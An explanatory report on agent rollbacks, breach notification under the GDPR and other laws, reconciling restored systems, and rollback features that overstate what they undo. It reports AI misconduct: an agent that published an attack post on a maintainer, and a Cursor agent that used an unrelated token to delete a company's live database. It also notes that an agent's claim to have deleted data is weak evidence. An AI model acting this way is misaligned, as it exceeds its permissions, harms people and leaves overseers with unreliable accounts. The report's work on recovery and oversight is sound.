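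On Friday, February 13, the technology site Ars Technica covered the story in an article containing quotes that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. It withdrew the article and admitted the error two days later in its *Editor's Note* (2026). The reporter lost their job, according to the OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026). An archived copy was still available, and Techdirt linked to it.

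According to The Shamblog, some readers took Ars Technica's withdrawal of the article to mean that the story itself was false, so Shambaugh asked the publication to restore the full text and state exactly what was wrong with it. When a publisher deletes a page without explanation, people who saw it or find an archived copy have to guess which parts were untrue.

The agent later published an apology but left the attack post online. Shambaugh had few legal ways to force its removal, because the post wasn't an intimate image, Shambaugh didn't own its copyright, and US law generally protects hosts from liability for what their users write. GitHub could still have removed it under its own rules.

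The operator let the agent run for six days after the attack, then shut it down and deleted its virtual machine, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). Deleting the machine would not have removed the post, because the blog's files were in a GitHub repository, but it may have destroyed the records that could have settled whether the agent acted alone. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the agent's account online as a public record.

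## When must personal data exposed by an agent be reported?

The billing agent's operator can roll back the machine and close the link to the spreadsheet of personal data that the agent shared at 10:08. But the duty to report arises from the exposure, so the company may still have to notify its customers and a regulator.

### What counts as a breach

The legal guide *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* explains that the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorized disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorized access to it. The definition covers accidents as well as attacks.

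An agent that exposes personal data by mistake has probably caused a security breach, even if it had permission to use the file service. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators that enforce the GDPR, treats employees' misaddressed emails as breaches in its *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Personal Data Breach Notification* (2022), even though the senders had permission to send email. There seems to be no reason to treat an agent's mistake differently. If the company's managers had decided to publish the spreadsheet, that would not be a security failure, though it would probably break other parts of the GDPR.

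A rollback can also cause a breach, because the definition includes loss and alteration. Suppose a customer corrects their address at 10:06 and the operator then restores the customer database to its 10:00 state. The company has lost the corrected address, which is personal data, and may send the next bill to a stranger. Most losses of this kind do little harm, but a hospital that lost a morning's allergy records could put patients in danger.

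### Risk thresholds

The GDPR's *CHAPTER IV Controller and processor* requires companies to notify the regulator of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people. If the breach is likely to cause a high risk, Article 34 requires the company to tell the affected people too. The company must keep an internal record of every breach, including those it doesn't report, so that the regulator can check its decisions.

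| Likely effect on people | Tell the regulator | Tell the people affected | Keep an internal record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is unlikely | No | No | Yes |
| Some risk | Within 72 hours, where feasible | No | Yes |
| High risk | Within 72 hours, where feasible | Without undue delay | Yes |

The company makes this assessment itself. It has to consider what the data reveals, how many people it describes, who received it and what they could do with it. A company that can't tell who downloaded a file will struggle to show that risk is unlikely, which is usually a reason to report.

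The notification describes the breach, the approximate number of people and records affected, the likely consequences, and what the company has done in response. The company can send the details in phases if it doesn't have them all yet, and it must give reasons if it misses the deadline. A company that fails to notify can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

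Under Article 34, a company doesn't have to contact people individually if the exposed data was unreadable, for example because of strong encryption, or if the company has since acted so that the high risk is no longer likely to materialize. Closing a link to the data before anyone has opened it could count as such an action, but restoring the agent's machine could not. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, the company can make a public announcement instead.

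### When a company becomes aware

The 72 hours start when the company becomes aware of the breach, which can be long after the exposure. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), a company is aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. A company that receives a vague warning can investigate briefly before the 72 hours start. If an outsider sends clear evidence, such as a copy of the exposed file, the company is aware immediately.

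A company can't use the investigation to postpone the deadline for long. The law firm Wyrick's *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines* warns that companies probably can't delay notification while they assess the risk, because the EDPB expects them to notify before they finish.

The start of the reporting period is harder to determine when an agent exposed the data. At 10:08 the only records of the sharing were in the agent's conversation and the file service's log, and no employee had read either. The GDPR places its duties on organizations, and an organization normally learns things through its staff, so an unread log entry probably doesn't start the reporting period by itself.

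Relying on this would be risky, because the EDPB also points out that the GDPR requires companies to have measures that establish immediately whether a breach has taken place. A company that gives an agent access to customer data and never checks its logs may have broken that requirement, even if it notifies within 72 hours of discovering the breach. Ignoring an automatic alert for a week would look worse, since a regulator could argue that the company had the evidence and chose not to read it.

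Suppose the agent writes, "I have made the customer list public, which may have been a mistake." An employee who reads this has good reason to check the file service at once. If the operator rolls back the conversation before anyone reads the message, the warning is lost but the list stays public. Rolling back after someone has read it doesn't reset the reporting deadline, because the company is still aware of the exposure. It also leaves the company with less evidence for its report.

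The remedy is to send the warning somewhere the rollback can't erase it. Many file services can email an administrator when a user shares a file publicly. An alert like this informs a person within minutes, whatever happens to the agent's memory.

A company can also learn of a breach from whoever ran the agent, as two organizations did when Anthropic told them that its models had broken in during tests. If the GDPR applied to such an organization and the notice showed that personal data was involved, the 72-hour reporting period would start around when the notice arrived.

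### Who has to report when the agent belongs to a vendor

The GDPR divides responsibility between controllers and processors. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. An AI agent is software, so it can't be a controller or a processor.

If the billing company rents its agent from a vendor, the company is normally the controller, because it decided to bill its customers and to use an agent to do it. The vendor and the file service are normally processors. The company has to notify the regulator and the customers, even if a fault in the vendor's software caused the exposure.

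The vendor must tell the company about a breach "without undue delay". The GDPR doesn't set a limit in hours, so many contracts do. Under the EDPB's guidelines, the company counts as aware of the breach once the vendor has informed it. A slow vendor therefore doesn't use up the company's 72 hours, but it leaves customers unprotected for longer.

Automatic recovery could make this worse. Suppose the vendor's software detects an error, restores a checkpoint and lets the agent continue, and the vendor's staff record the incident as resolved. If they know the agent had already shared the spreadsheet, they have to tell the company, even if the recovery succeeded. The contract should include this requirement explicitly, because the vendor may otherwise treat a successful restore as the end of the incident.

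A vendor that uses the data for its own purposes, such as training a model on customers' files, becomes a controller for that use and would have its own duty to report a breach of that copy. The roles of controller and processor can be difficult to separate, since the vendor designs most of what the agent does and the customer may control only a few settings.

A May 21, 2026 draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, would extend the duty of "data protection by default" from controllers to processors. Under that duty, a system's default settings must not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people without someone's intervention. A vendor whose agent creates public links by default would have trouble complying.

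### When a recipient's deletion is enough

Companies that send data to the wrong person usually ask them to delete it. Whether this lowers the risk enough to avoid a report depends on the data and on how far the company can trust the recipients. The EDPB's 2022 guidelines work through several examples:

| What happened | What the company did | Tell the regulator? | Tell the people affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
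| An insurance agent could see data on about two dozen customers of other agents, because of a badly configured spreadsheet | The insurance agent, who was bound by professional secrecy, reported the error and confirmed the deletion in writing | No | No |
| A shop swapped two customers' packages, with the bills inside | Asked for the goods back and for the recipients to destroy any copies of the bills | No | No |
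| An organizer sent a list of 15 course participants to 15 former participants instead of the hotel | Noticed at once and asked the recipients to delete it | No | No |
| An insurer put two customers' letters in one envelope | Asked for the misdirected letter back | Yes | No |
| A public employment office emailed job seekers a file with more than 60,000 people's details, including social security numbers | Asked every recipient to delete it | Yes | Yes |

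The written confirmation was credible because the insurance agent was the only recipient, had a professional duty of secrecy and had reported the mistake voluntarily. The employment office made a similar request, but it could not stop any of its many recipients from passing the file on. The file also contained social security numbers, which made it useful to criminals.

The number of recipients doesn't by itself determine whether an exposure must be reported. The course list went to 15 people and included two participants' lactose intolerance, which is health data, yet the EDPB considered the risk low. The insurer's letter reached only one person, but it contained a date of birth, a vehicle registration number and insurance prices. The EDPB thought the recipient might conceivably post it online or contact the other customer, so the insurer had to notify the regulator.

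Even a trustworthy confirmation doesn't mean that no breach took place, and all five companies had to record the incident internally. The recipient may also confirm deletion without knowing that a copy survives in a backup or a synchronized folder. If the recipient is an AI agent, its claim to have deleted the file is weak evidence until a person checks.

### The spreadsheet, hour by hour

Suppose the spreadsheet lists the names, home addresses and overdue balances of 1,200 customers in the EU. The agent made it readable by anyone with the link and posted the link on a public support forum. The company's response might go as follows:

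| Time | Hours on the clock | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:08 | Not started | The agent shares the spreadsheet and posts the link |
| Monday 10:10 | Not started | The operator notices the mistaken emails and rolls back the machine, but doesn't know about the sharing |
| Monday 13:00 | 0 | A customer sends the company a screenshot of the list |
| Monday 13:10 | Less than 1 | Staff close the link, delete the forum post and save the file service's access log |
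| Monday 15:00 | 2 | The log shows ten downloads: one by the customer, one by the company's accountant and eight by strangers |
| Monday 17:00 | 4 | The accountant and the customer confirm in writing that they have deleted their copies |
| Tuesday 11:00 | 22 | The company decides that the breach is likely to cause a high risk |
| Tuesday 15:00 | 26 | It notifies the regulator, giving approximate figures where necessary |
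| Tuesday 17:00 | 28 | It emails the 1,200 customers |
| Thursday 13:00 | 72 | The deadline for notifying the regulator passes |
| The following week | | It sends the regulator the remaining details and completes its internal record |

The reporting deadline runs from 13:00 because the screenshot leaves little doubt that personal data was exposed. The 2 hours and 52 minutes before that don't count toward the deadline, but the regulator may ask why, when the operator found the mistaken emails, nobody checked what else the agent had done. A log of tool calls stored outside the machine would have shown the sharing at 10:10.

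Treating the risk as high is a matter of judgment. A fraudster who knows that a particular person owes $340 to a particular company can write a convincing demand for payment, and the company can't contact the eight strangers who have the list. Someone could still reasonably argue that 1,200 balances don't amount to a high risk, and names and addresses alone are often easy to find. Even so, warning the customers costs little and gives them a chance to ignore a fraudulent demand.

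The notice should describe what the list contained, when it was public, what could happen and whom to contact. The EDPB recommends sending it separately from other messages, so the company shouldn't combine it with its correction of the mistaken 10:07 email. Reassuring customers that the company has "restored its systems" would be pointless, since the restoration doesn't affect the eight copies.

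With different evidence, the duties could change a lot:

- If the operator closed the link at 10:09 and a reliable log shows that nobody opened it, the company probably needs only an internal record.
- If the accountant was the only person who opened it, the case resembles the insurance agent's, and a written confirmation of deletion may be enough.
- If the file service keeps no access log, the company has to consider that anyone who visited the forum may have a copy. It should probably notify the regulator.
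- If the spreadsheet also contained passwords or bank details, the company should warn customers immediately, without waiting to complete its report to the regulator.

### Deadlines outside the EU

If an agent exposes a spreadsheet of customers from several places, the company may have to follow several sets of rules. The UK kept the EU's approach after Brexit, and its version of GDPR Article 33, *Notification of a personal data breach to the Commissioner*, has the same 72-hour limit. In the United States, every state has its own breach law, and federal rules cover particular industries.

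| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline for telling an authority | Deadline for telling people |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | A breach, unless risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after awareness, where feasible | Without undue delay, if the risk is high |
| UK GDPR | The same | 72 hours after awareness, where feasible | Without undue delay, if the risk is high |
| California's breach law | Someone acquires certain kinds of unencrypted data without authorization | 15 days after telling people, if more than 500 residents are affected | 30 days after discovery, with limited exceptions |
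| US health-data rules (HIPAA) | An improper disclosure of unsecured patient data, unless the probability of compromise is low | 60 days after discovery for 500 or more people; 60 days after the end of the year for fewer | Without unreasonable delay, and at most 60 days after discovery |
| US securities rule of 2023 | A material cybersecurity incident at a public company | Four business days after the company decides it is material | No separate duty, but the filing is public |

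California's 30-day limit took effect in January 2026. The state's law covers a list of sensitive items, such as a person's name together with a social security number, medical information, or a bank account number with the code needed to use it. Names, home addresses and overdue balances aren't on the list. The billing company might therefore have to notify its customers in France about the file, but not those in California.

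HIPAA applies to health providers, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. A company uses four factors to assess the probability that data was compromised: the kind of data, who received it, whether anyone viewed it, and how far the company has reduced the risk. If a trustworthy recipient confirms deleting the data, that counts as reducing the risk, much as it does for the EDPB.

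HIPAA is also clearer than the GDPR about unread logs. It treats a breach as discovered on the first day the company knew of it or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence". If a hospital's agent exposes patient records and an ordinary check of the logs would have revealed it that day, the 60-day reporting period can start then, even if nobody checks for a month.

The securities rule exists to inform investors, and its reporting deadline runs from when the company decides that the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must decide this without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted the rule, it explained that an accidental exposure of customer data can count as an incident even without an attacker. Exposing a list of 1,200 unpaid bills would almost never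 be material to a large company, but an agent's exposure of millions of accounts might be.

### The EU's proposed changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. According to Conventus Law, the original version would extend companies' deadline for reporting a breach to 96 hours and require them to report only "high risk" breaches, which would exempt many smaller ones. It would also create a single point for reporting several kinds of incident.

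Member states have since changed parts of it:

| | Current law | Commission's proposal | Council draft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 72 hours | 96 hours | 72 hours |
| Breaches to report | All, unless risk is unlikely | Those likely to cause a high risk | Those likely to cause a high risk |
| Where to report | The privacy regulator | One entry point for the whole EU | One entry point in each country |

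The higher threshold would probably matter more than an extra day. Companies would have to tell the regulator only about breaches serious enough that they must also tell customers, so the insurer that put two letters in one envelope would no longer have to report. The regulator would be less likely to catch a company that had underestimated a risk. Under the May draft, the EDPB would publish lists of circumstances that are and aren't likely to create a high risk, which should help companies judge borderline cases.

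Governments objected to a single EU entry point because it might complicate incident response and endanger national security, according to a June 2026 note from the Council of the EU. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that their agreed position of October 21 replaces it with national entry points and an EU-level information point. Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), expects even a single entry point to have limited impact, because one incident can trigger duties under several laws and it would not cover all of them.

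None of this is law yet. The Council can't begin negotiating with the European Parliament until Parliament adopts its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected in February 2027. That date may slip, since *Digital Omnibus*, an article from the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in early December that Parliament's talks had paused because of disagreements within its largest political group.

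For now, companies should keep working to the 72-hour deadline and the lower reporting threshold. A common notification template may come sooner than changes to either. According to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026), the EDPB adopted one in June 2026 and took comments on it until August.

### Regulators and AI tools

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office said in a January 2026 report on agentic AI that organizations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop or deploy. A company therefore can't avoid reporting a breach by saying that the agent acted on its own.

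Most known exposures involving AI tools began with a person's action rather than an agent's. In 2024 the Dutch privacy regulator said it had received several breach reports about employees who put personal data into chatbots, including a medical practice worker who entered patients' details. In October 2025 the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority in Australia disclosed that a former contractor had uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT in March 2025. The file had more than 12,000 rows, and the authority initially estimated that the upload affected up to 3,000 people. The authority gave notice more than six months after the upload, partly because it had to work out whose details were in the file.

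It is unclear whether any regulator has ruled on an agent that exposed personal data without a person telling it to. Such a case probably wouldn't need a new definition of a breach, since the EDPB's examples depend on what the data was and who received it. The harder argument would be about prevention, because the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk and a regulator could ask why a billing agent had permission to create public links.

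## How is a restored system brought back into line with the outside world?

After the 10:10 rollback, the billing company's database lists the supplier's invoice as unpaid, but the card processor's records show a payment at 10:05. If the agent resumes from this database, it may well pay again. Before the agent resumes, the company needs to reconcile the restored records, which means comparing them with outside evidence of what happened and repairing the differences.

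Reconciling a restored system with the outside world is similar to checking a company's books against its bank statement. It is harder because the restored records have a gap, and software may already be acting on them.

### The procedure

The order matters, because anything that runs on the wrong records creates more differences to repair.

1. Stop the agent, scheduled jobs, queued tasks and automatic retries. Some of these run on other machines, so rolling back the agent's machine doesn't stop them.
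2. Fix the time window. It starts at the checkpoint and ends when the last of this work stopped, which may be well after the rollback. A few extra minutes at each end allow for clocks that disagree and requests that were in transit.
3. Collect outside evidence for the whole window and save copies, because some services keep their logs for only a few days.
4. Match each outside event to a restored record by a stable identifier, such as a payment reference.
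5. Sort the differences. An effect is missing if the database has no entry for it, duplicate if it happened more than once, and conflicting if both sides have an entry but the details disagree.
6. Repair the database, then deal with any effects that were themselves mistakes.
7. Take a new checkpoint, and only then let the agent and the queues resume. Without a new checkpoint, the next rollback would return to 10:00 and erase the repairs.

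No single source of evidence covers everything:

| Evidence | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bank and card records | That a payment exists, and how far it has progressed | Payments the bank has not processed yet |
| Mail logs | That the receiving server accepted a message | Whether anyone read it |
| Webhook deliveries | Which events a service reported, and when | Events whose notices expired or failed; one event can also appear twice |
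| A provider's status page | Whether the service had problems during the window | What happened to any particular request |

Amounts and dates are poor identifiers, since two genuine invoices can share both. Payment references, email message IDs and commit hashes work better. The restored database's record numbers can be misleading. If the database numbers invoices in order, restoring it also sets the counter back, so the next invoice may get a number that a customer has already seen on a different invoice. The operator should move the counter past every number that appears in the outside evidence.

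### Five records from the billing agent

Suppose the operator stopped the agent at 10:10 but forgot about a job queue on another machine, which kept retrying until 10:15, so the window is 10:00 to 10:15. Suppose also the agent tried to send a customer an $80 refund at 10:09, and a log of tool calls on a separate machine recorded the request but no reply.

| Record | Restored database | Outside evidence | Result | Repair |
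|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 supplier invoice | Unpaid | Card processor: one payment at 10:05 | Missing | Enter the payment with the processor's reference |
| Late-fee email to one customer | Not sent | Mailing service: sent at 10:07 and 10:12 | Duplicate | Enter both emails and send one correction |
| A customer's address | Old address | Web server log: customer changed it at 10:06 | Conflicting | Enter the new address |
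| Shared spreadsheet | No entry | File service: public link created at 10:08 | Missing | Enter the sharing, close the link and assess the breach |
| $80 refund | Not sent | Tool-call log: request at 10:09, no reply; payment service: no refund found | Unknown | Don't send it again yet |

The invoice needs only a new database entry, and no money should be transferred. The email was false and the customer received it twice, so the customer should get a single correction that mentions both copies.

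No general rule, such as "the newest value wins", resolves every conflict. The customer is the best authority on their own address, and the bank on whether it made a transfer. If an employee had typed in a third address at 10:14, somebody would have to ask the customer.

As a final check, the company can take its bank balance at 10:00, subtract the later payments now in its database and add the later receipts. If the result differs from the bank's current balance, the company has missed something in the reconciliation or a payment is still pending.

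Even after the database is corrected, the agent's restored conversation can still contain a plan to pay the invoice, so the operator should add the reconciled facts to the conversation or start a new one.

### Replaying what customers did

The company wants to reapply the address change because it came from a customer, but reapplying the agent's payment would be a mistake. A separate log of everything that came in from outside therefore makes reconciliation faster.

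In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) describe an undo system they built for an email store. Their software logs each incoming message and user request before it reaches the mail system. When something goes wrong, the operator rewinds the whole system, repairs the fault, and has the software replay the logged requests on the repaired version. The logging slowed the system only slightly, and a single disk could hold days or weeks of logs.

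Replay can produce a different result from the one people already saw. Suppose a virus spreads through the mail store on Monday. On Wednesday the operator rewinds to Sunday, installs a filter and replays three days of mail. A user who read an infected message on Tuesday now finds it missing. Brown and Patterson's software tracks such differences and compensates for them, for example with a message explaining why the user's mail has changed.

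The billing company could log incoming web requests and webhooks in the same way. It would still have to block outgoing actions during the replay, because replaying an address change might automatically send the customer another confirmation email.

### GitHub's 954 writes

A 2018 outage at GitHub shows how much work a brief loss of connection can cause. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), maintenance cut the connection to its main data center on the US East Coast for 43 seconds, and software made the West Coast databases primary. The East Coast databases held a few seconds of changes that had not reached the West Coast. The West Coast databases then accepted new changes for nearly 40 minutes while engineers worked out what had happened. Neither side had a complete copy, and discarding either side's changes would have lost users' work.

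About 27 minutes after the outage began, GitHub paused webhook deliveries and website builds to protect the data it already had. It then restored databases from backups and synchronized them across its two sites before restarting the paused jobs. The service stayed degraded for just over 24 hours, which GitHub accepted in order to keep users' data consistent.

Pausing the queues also caused some messages to be lost. When GitHub restarted the queues, more than five million webhook events and 80,000 builds were waiting. About 200,000 of the webhook messages had passed an internal time limit, and the system dropped them. Engineers paused the queue again and extended the limit. An operator who stops a queue should therefore check how long its messages can wait before they expire. A company that reconciles from webhooks also can't treat a missing webhook as proof that an event never happened.

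GitHub still had to sort through the East Coast changes. One of the busiest groups of databases had 954 of them. GitHub looked for changes that software could merge automatically and changes that required contacting users. Users had already redone some changes, presumably because their work had disappeared, so merging those would have created duplicates. When GitHub published its analysis on October 30, more than a week after the outage, people were still reconciling those few seconds of changes by hand.

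### Why a timeout proves nothing

A timeout means only that the caller stopped waiting. The $80 refund request may never have reached the payment service. It may have succeeded, but the reply was lost. Or the service may have accepted it but not finished processing it. The agent sees the same error in all three cases.

Asking the service doesn't always establish whether the refund went through. A reply that shows the refund is good evidence that it did, but "not found" is weaker evidence that it didn't, as Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*. The service's search may lag behind its payments, or the request may still be in progress. If the company sends a second refund then, both can go through.

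The company needs to know the longest time the service can take to finish a request it has accepted, and the longest time before the result shows up in a search. Suppose the service guarantees limits of 30 minutes and 5 minutes. A search at 10:26 is too early to rule out the refund, but if a search after 10:44 still finds nothing, the refund didn't happen, provided the request can't be stuck somewhere on its way to the service. If the service makes no such guarantee, the company can't rule out the refund this way, however long it waits.

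### How agents handle a lost reply

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents recover from this kind of failure. It has 36 workflows in eight areas of business software, including payments, databases and messaging, all running on simulated services. Each test paired two runs with the same starting conditions. In one run everything worked, and in the other the service carried out the action but its reply never reached the agent.

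The main study used 12 of the workflows, two agent frameworks, three recovery methods and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. With 20 repetitions of each combination, this came to 2,880 pairs. Let $C_i$ be 1 if the agent succeeded in the fault-free run of pair $i$, and $F_i$ be 1 if it succeeded in the run with the lost reply. The agents succeeded in 83.5% of the fault-free runs. Among those pairs, the share in which they also recovered was

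$$\frac{\sum_i C_i F_i}{\sum_i C_i} = \frac{1{,}124}{2{,}406} \approx 46.7\%$$

Counting only pairs with $C_i = 1$ leaves out workflows the model couldn't do anyway. An agent that finished the job but caused a duplicate was counted as failing.

The simplest recovery method repeated a failed call up to three times and caused duplicates in 53.3% of its trials. A second method kept a local journal of calls but could not check the service. Its recovery rate was 43.9%, compared with 42.8% for plain retries.

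The third method attached an idempotency key to every call and reached 53.5%. The average is low because only three of the 12 services recognized the keys. On those three, the agents recovered every time with no duplicates. Recovery rose from 40% to 100% for subscription renewals and from 65% to 100% for wire transfers. The third service had a perfect score even with plain retries. On five services with no protection, plain retries caused a duplicate in all 400 trials. The overall percentages therefore depend heavily on which services the researchers chose.

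Newer models did no better. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed about 80% of the fault-free runs but recovered in only 21% and 22% of cases with plain retries. Gemini's runs caused duplicates in 66% of trials and GLM's in 51%. These results are weak evidence about the models' judgment, because the software repeated the call as part of the recovery method. When the researchers made all 12 services recognize keys, both models recovered in 97% of cases and caused no duplicates.

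Sah and colleagues also moved the fault to different moments and added a method that checks the service before repeating a call. The table gives recovery rates for the two newer models on four workflows:

| When the fault happened | Plain retry | Idempotency key | Check, then retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the reply | 43% | 46% | 75% |

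Retrying is safe if nothing has happened yet, but the agent often can't tell whether anything has. A half-finished change is the hardest to repair. Checking first helped with a cloud deployment, where the agent could see that the new service existed and continue from there. It didn't help in the Git workflow, where the interrupted command had left a lock file that blocked further work. The agent would have needed a way to see the file and a safe way to remove it.

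The checking method looks better in another of the researchers' tests, where it recovered in every scored case on 11 workflows. In seven of those workflows, though, the check couldn't establish whether the action had taken effect, and the software didn't repeat the call. That was always the right choice in this test because the action had always taken effect. A company can't be sure of that after a real timeout, and if a refund never went out, not repeating the call would leave it unpaid.

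### Acting on incomplete evidence

Zhu and colleagues designed a method for choosing the next step when the outcome is unknown. The software keeps a set $B$ of every state the world could be in, given the evidence so far. After taking an action $a$ and observing a result $o$, it replaces $B$ with a new set:

$$B_{\text{new}} = \{\,\text{next}(s, a) \;\mid\; s \in B \text{ and } \text{result}(s, a) = o\,\}$$

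Here, $\text{next}(s, a)$ is the state that would follow from $s$, and $\text{result}(s, a)$ is what the software would observe in that case. The formula removes every state $s$ for which $\text{result}(s, a)$ differs from what the software actually observed.

For the $80 refund, the set starts with three possibilities: the request never arrived, it succeeded, or it is still in progress. If the service's search has no delay, "not found" rules out only success. The software may then search again, wait, retry, compensate or hand the job to a person, but it rejects any action that would cause harm in even one remaining state. It allows waiting but rejects a retry without an idempotency key, because the customer would be paid twice if the first request were still in progress, however unlikely that is. The software reports the job as complete only if it is complete in every remaining state and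 will stay so when pending requests finish.

The researchers first tested this without a language model, on 37 simulated cases. A planner that looked several steps ahead safely completed 28, as did each of three simpler methods, including a fixed set of rules that checks first and then waits. The planner saved a little in simulated fees compared with the next cheapest method, but it took about 9.5 seconds in total to choose its actions, while the others took 0.13 to 0.14 seconds. The simple rules are probably enough for most companies.

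In one of the unfinished cases, the action had taken effect, but the service offered no way to confirm it. The software left the job open, which was correct given the available evidence.

In the second test, two small open models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, each chose the actions in 29 cases, both with and without the planner's recommended next step. In both versions, the models had the same evidence and the software blocked unsafe actions. The models completed 30 of 58 runs with the recommendation and 9 without it. The software blocked 123 unsafe proposals with the recommendation and 317 without it. The study didn't test advice from the simple rules, which might have helped as much.

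All the cases were synthetic, and the software received a complete list of the ways each service might behave. Real services don't publish such a list, and an incomplete one could make an unsafe action look safe. The rule about rejecting actions is still useful without the planner, because an operator can apply it by hand to a single payment.

Some cases have to go to a person. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the handoff include the requests already sent, the effects known to have happened, the possibilities still open, the work remaining, the actions the person may take and the resources already used. With this information, an employee handling the refund would know to phone the payment service with the request's reference rather than press "refund" again.

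### Rebuilding PocketOS from payment records

In April 2026, PocketOS, a small software company, had to reconcile three months of records. Car rental companies use its software to manage reservations, payments and customers. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post by the company's founder, describes how an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem while working in a test environment. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at the hosting company Railway. It did this with an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume contained the live database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

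PocketOS's regular backups were on the same volume and disappeared with it. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, but by then it was Saturday morning, and people were arriving to collect cars that the rental companies had no record of renting to them.

Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendar entries and confirmation emails. Each source could supply only part of a booking. For example, a payment record shows who paid and how much, but may not show which car they reserved. Companies that had joined PocketOS in the past three months were still paying through Stripe but had no account in the restored database. Crane expected that mismatch alone to take weeks to fix.

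Railway then restored the missing data. It had offsite copies for disasters such as a data center fire. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive connecting with Crane, though this was about two days after the deletion. Abdelwahab writes that the customer got all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full".

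If lost data is recovered late, the company has to reconcile its records again. The recovered database would have ended on Friday, while the one PocketOS had been using since then contained bookings rebuilt by hand and any changes customers had made over the weekend. Replacing the newer database with the recovered one would lose the weekend's changes, and merging the two without matching identifiers would enter many bookings twice. A company in this position should record which entries it rebuilt by hand and from what source, so that it can replace them if the originals turn up.

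Other customers couldn't count on the same outcome. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told a customer who had lost a volume on April 13 that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway changed this after the PocketOS incident and announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that customers now have 48 hours to reverse a deletion made through the API, as they already did for deletions made on its website. A customer whose agent deletes a volume on Friday afternoon and who doesn't notice until Monday would still be too late.

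## Do rollback features and agents' own reports overstate recovery?

A company can repair the effects a rollback missed only if it knows about them. It may overlook them if the wording of the rollback feature implies a full recovery, or if the agent reports that it has restored everything.

### What a rewind button promises

In Claude Code, the `/rewind` command lets the user pick one of their earlier prompts and choose "Restore code and conversation" or restore only one of the two. Anthropic describes this as a way to "quickly undo changes". Further down, under "Limitations", the same page lists changes that rewinding doesn't cover. It doesn't restore files that a shell command changed, and it usually doesn't restore edits by a subagent, a helper agent that handles part of the job.

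Suppose Claude Code edits three files with its editing tool and deletes two others with a shell command. "Restore code" reverts the three edited files, but the other two stay deleted. If the agent had used only shell commands, the menu would have no option to restore code. Users who know that the feature doesn't track shell commands could infer why.

The menu does show one warning, "Restored the code, but skipped N files", if a restore skips certain linked files. This appears only after the restore and doesn't cover the two files that the shell command deleted. The user can see which linked files the restore skipped only if they turned on debug logging beforehand.

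Developers who build their own agents with Anthropic's software kit see the shell exclusion earlier, near the top of the kit's page. A previous version of that page, *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, put the exclusion in a warning box just below the promise to "undo unwanted changes". After a successful rewind from the command line, the user sees "Files rewound to state at message" and an identifier. That message is accurate for the files the software tracks, but a user could easily take it to mean that the whole project was rewound.

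Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), another set of tools for building agents, also has a rewind feature. Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* begins by telling developers that the feature lets them "undo mistakes". Its last section warns that rewinding doesn't manage outside systems and that developers must restore those themselves. Developers may read this warning, but a customer using the finished app might see only an "undo" button.

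Sometimes the warning about what rollback can't undo appears only outside the product. Rubrik, a data security company, released a rewind feature in August 2025 for changes that agents make to files, databases and code. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Rubrik's head of AI warns that bank transfers and actions outside a company's control are harder to undo.

An undo can also change more than the user expects. *ACRFence* lists problems with the coding tool Cursor, including an undo that reverted the work of unrelated agents.

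### Whether products mark what they cannot undo

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an interface make clear when an action, such as sending an email, cannot be undone, and offer the best alternative. Before a user confirms a rollback, no widely used product appears to list the outside actions that the rollback will leave in place. Neither Anthropic's nor Google's documentation describes such a list.

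It seems feasible to show developers a list of the external actions that a rollback may not have undone. When a developer rewinds a session in Google's ADK, the undone requests stay in a log, although the model no longer receives them. Software could search that log for tool calls that reached outside services and show them next to the "undo" button. It would sometimes have to infer what a tool had done, but even with an incomplete list, the operator of a billing agent would know to check the payments and emails it had sent.

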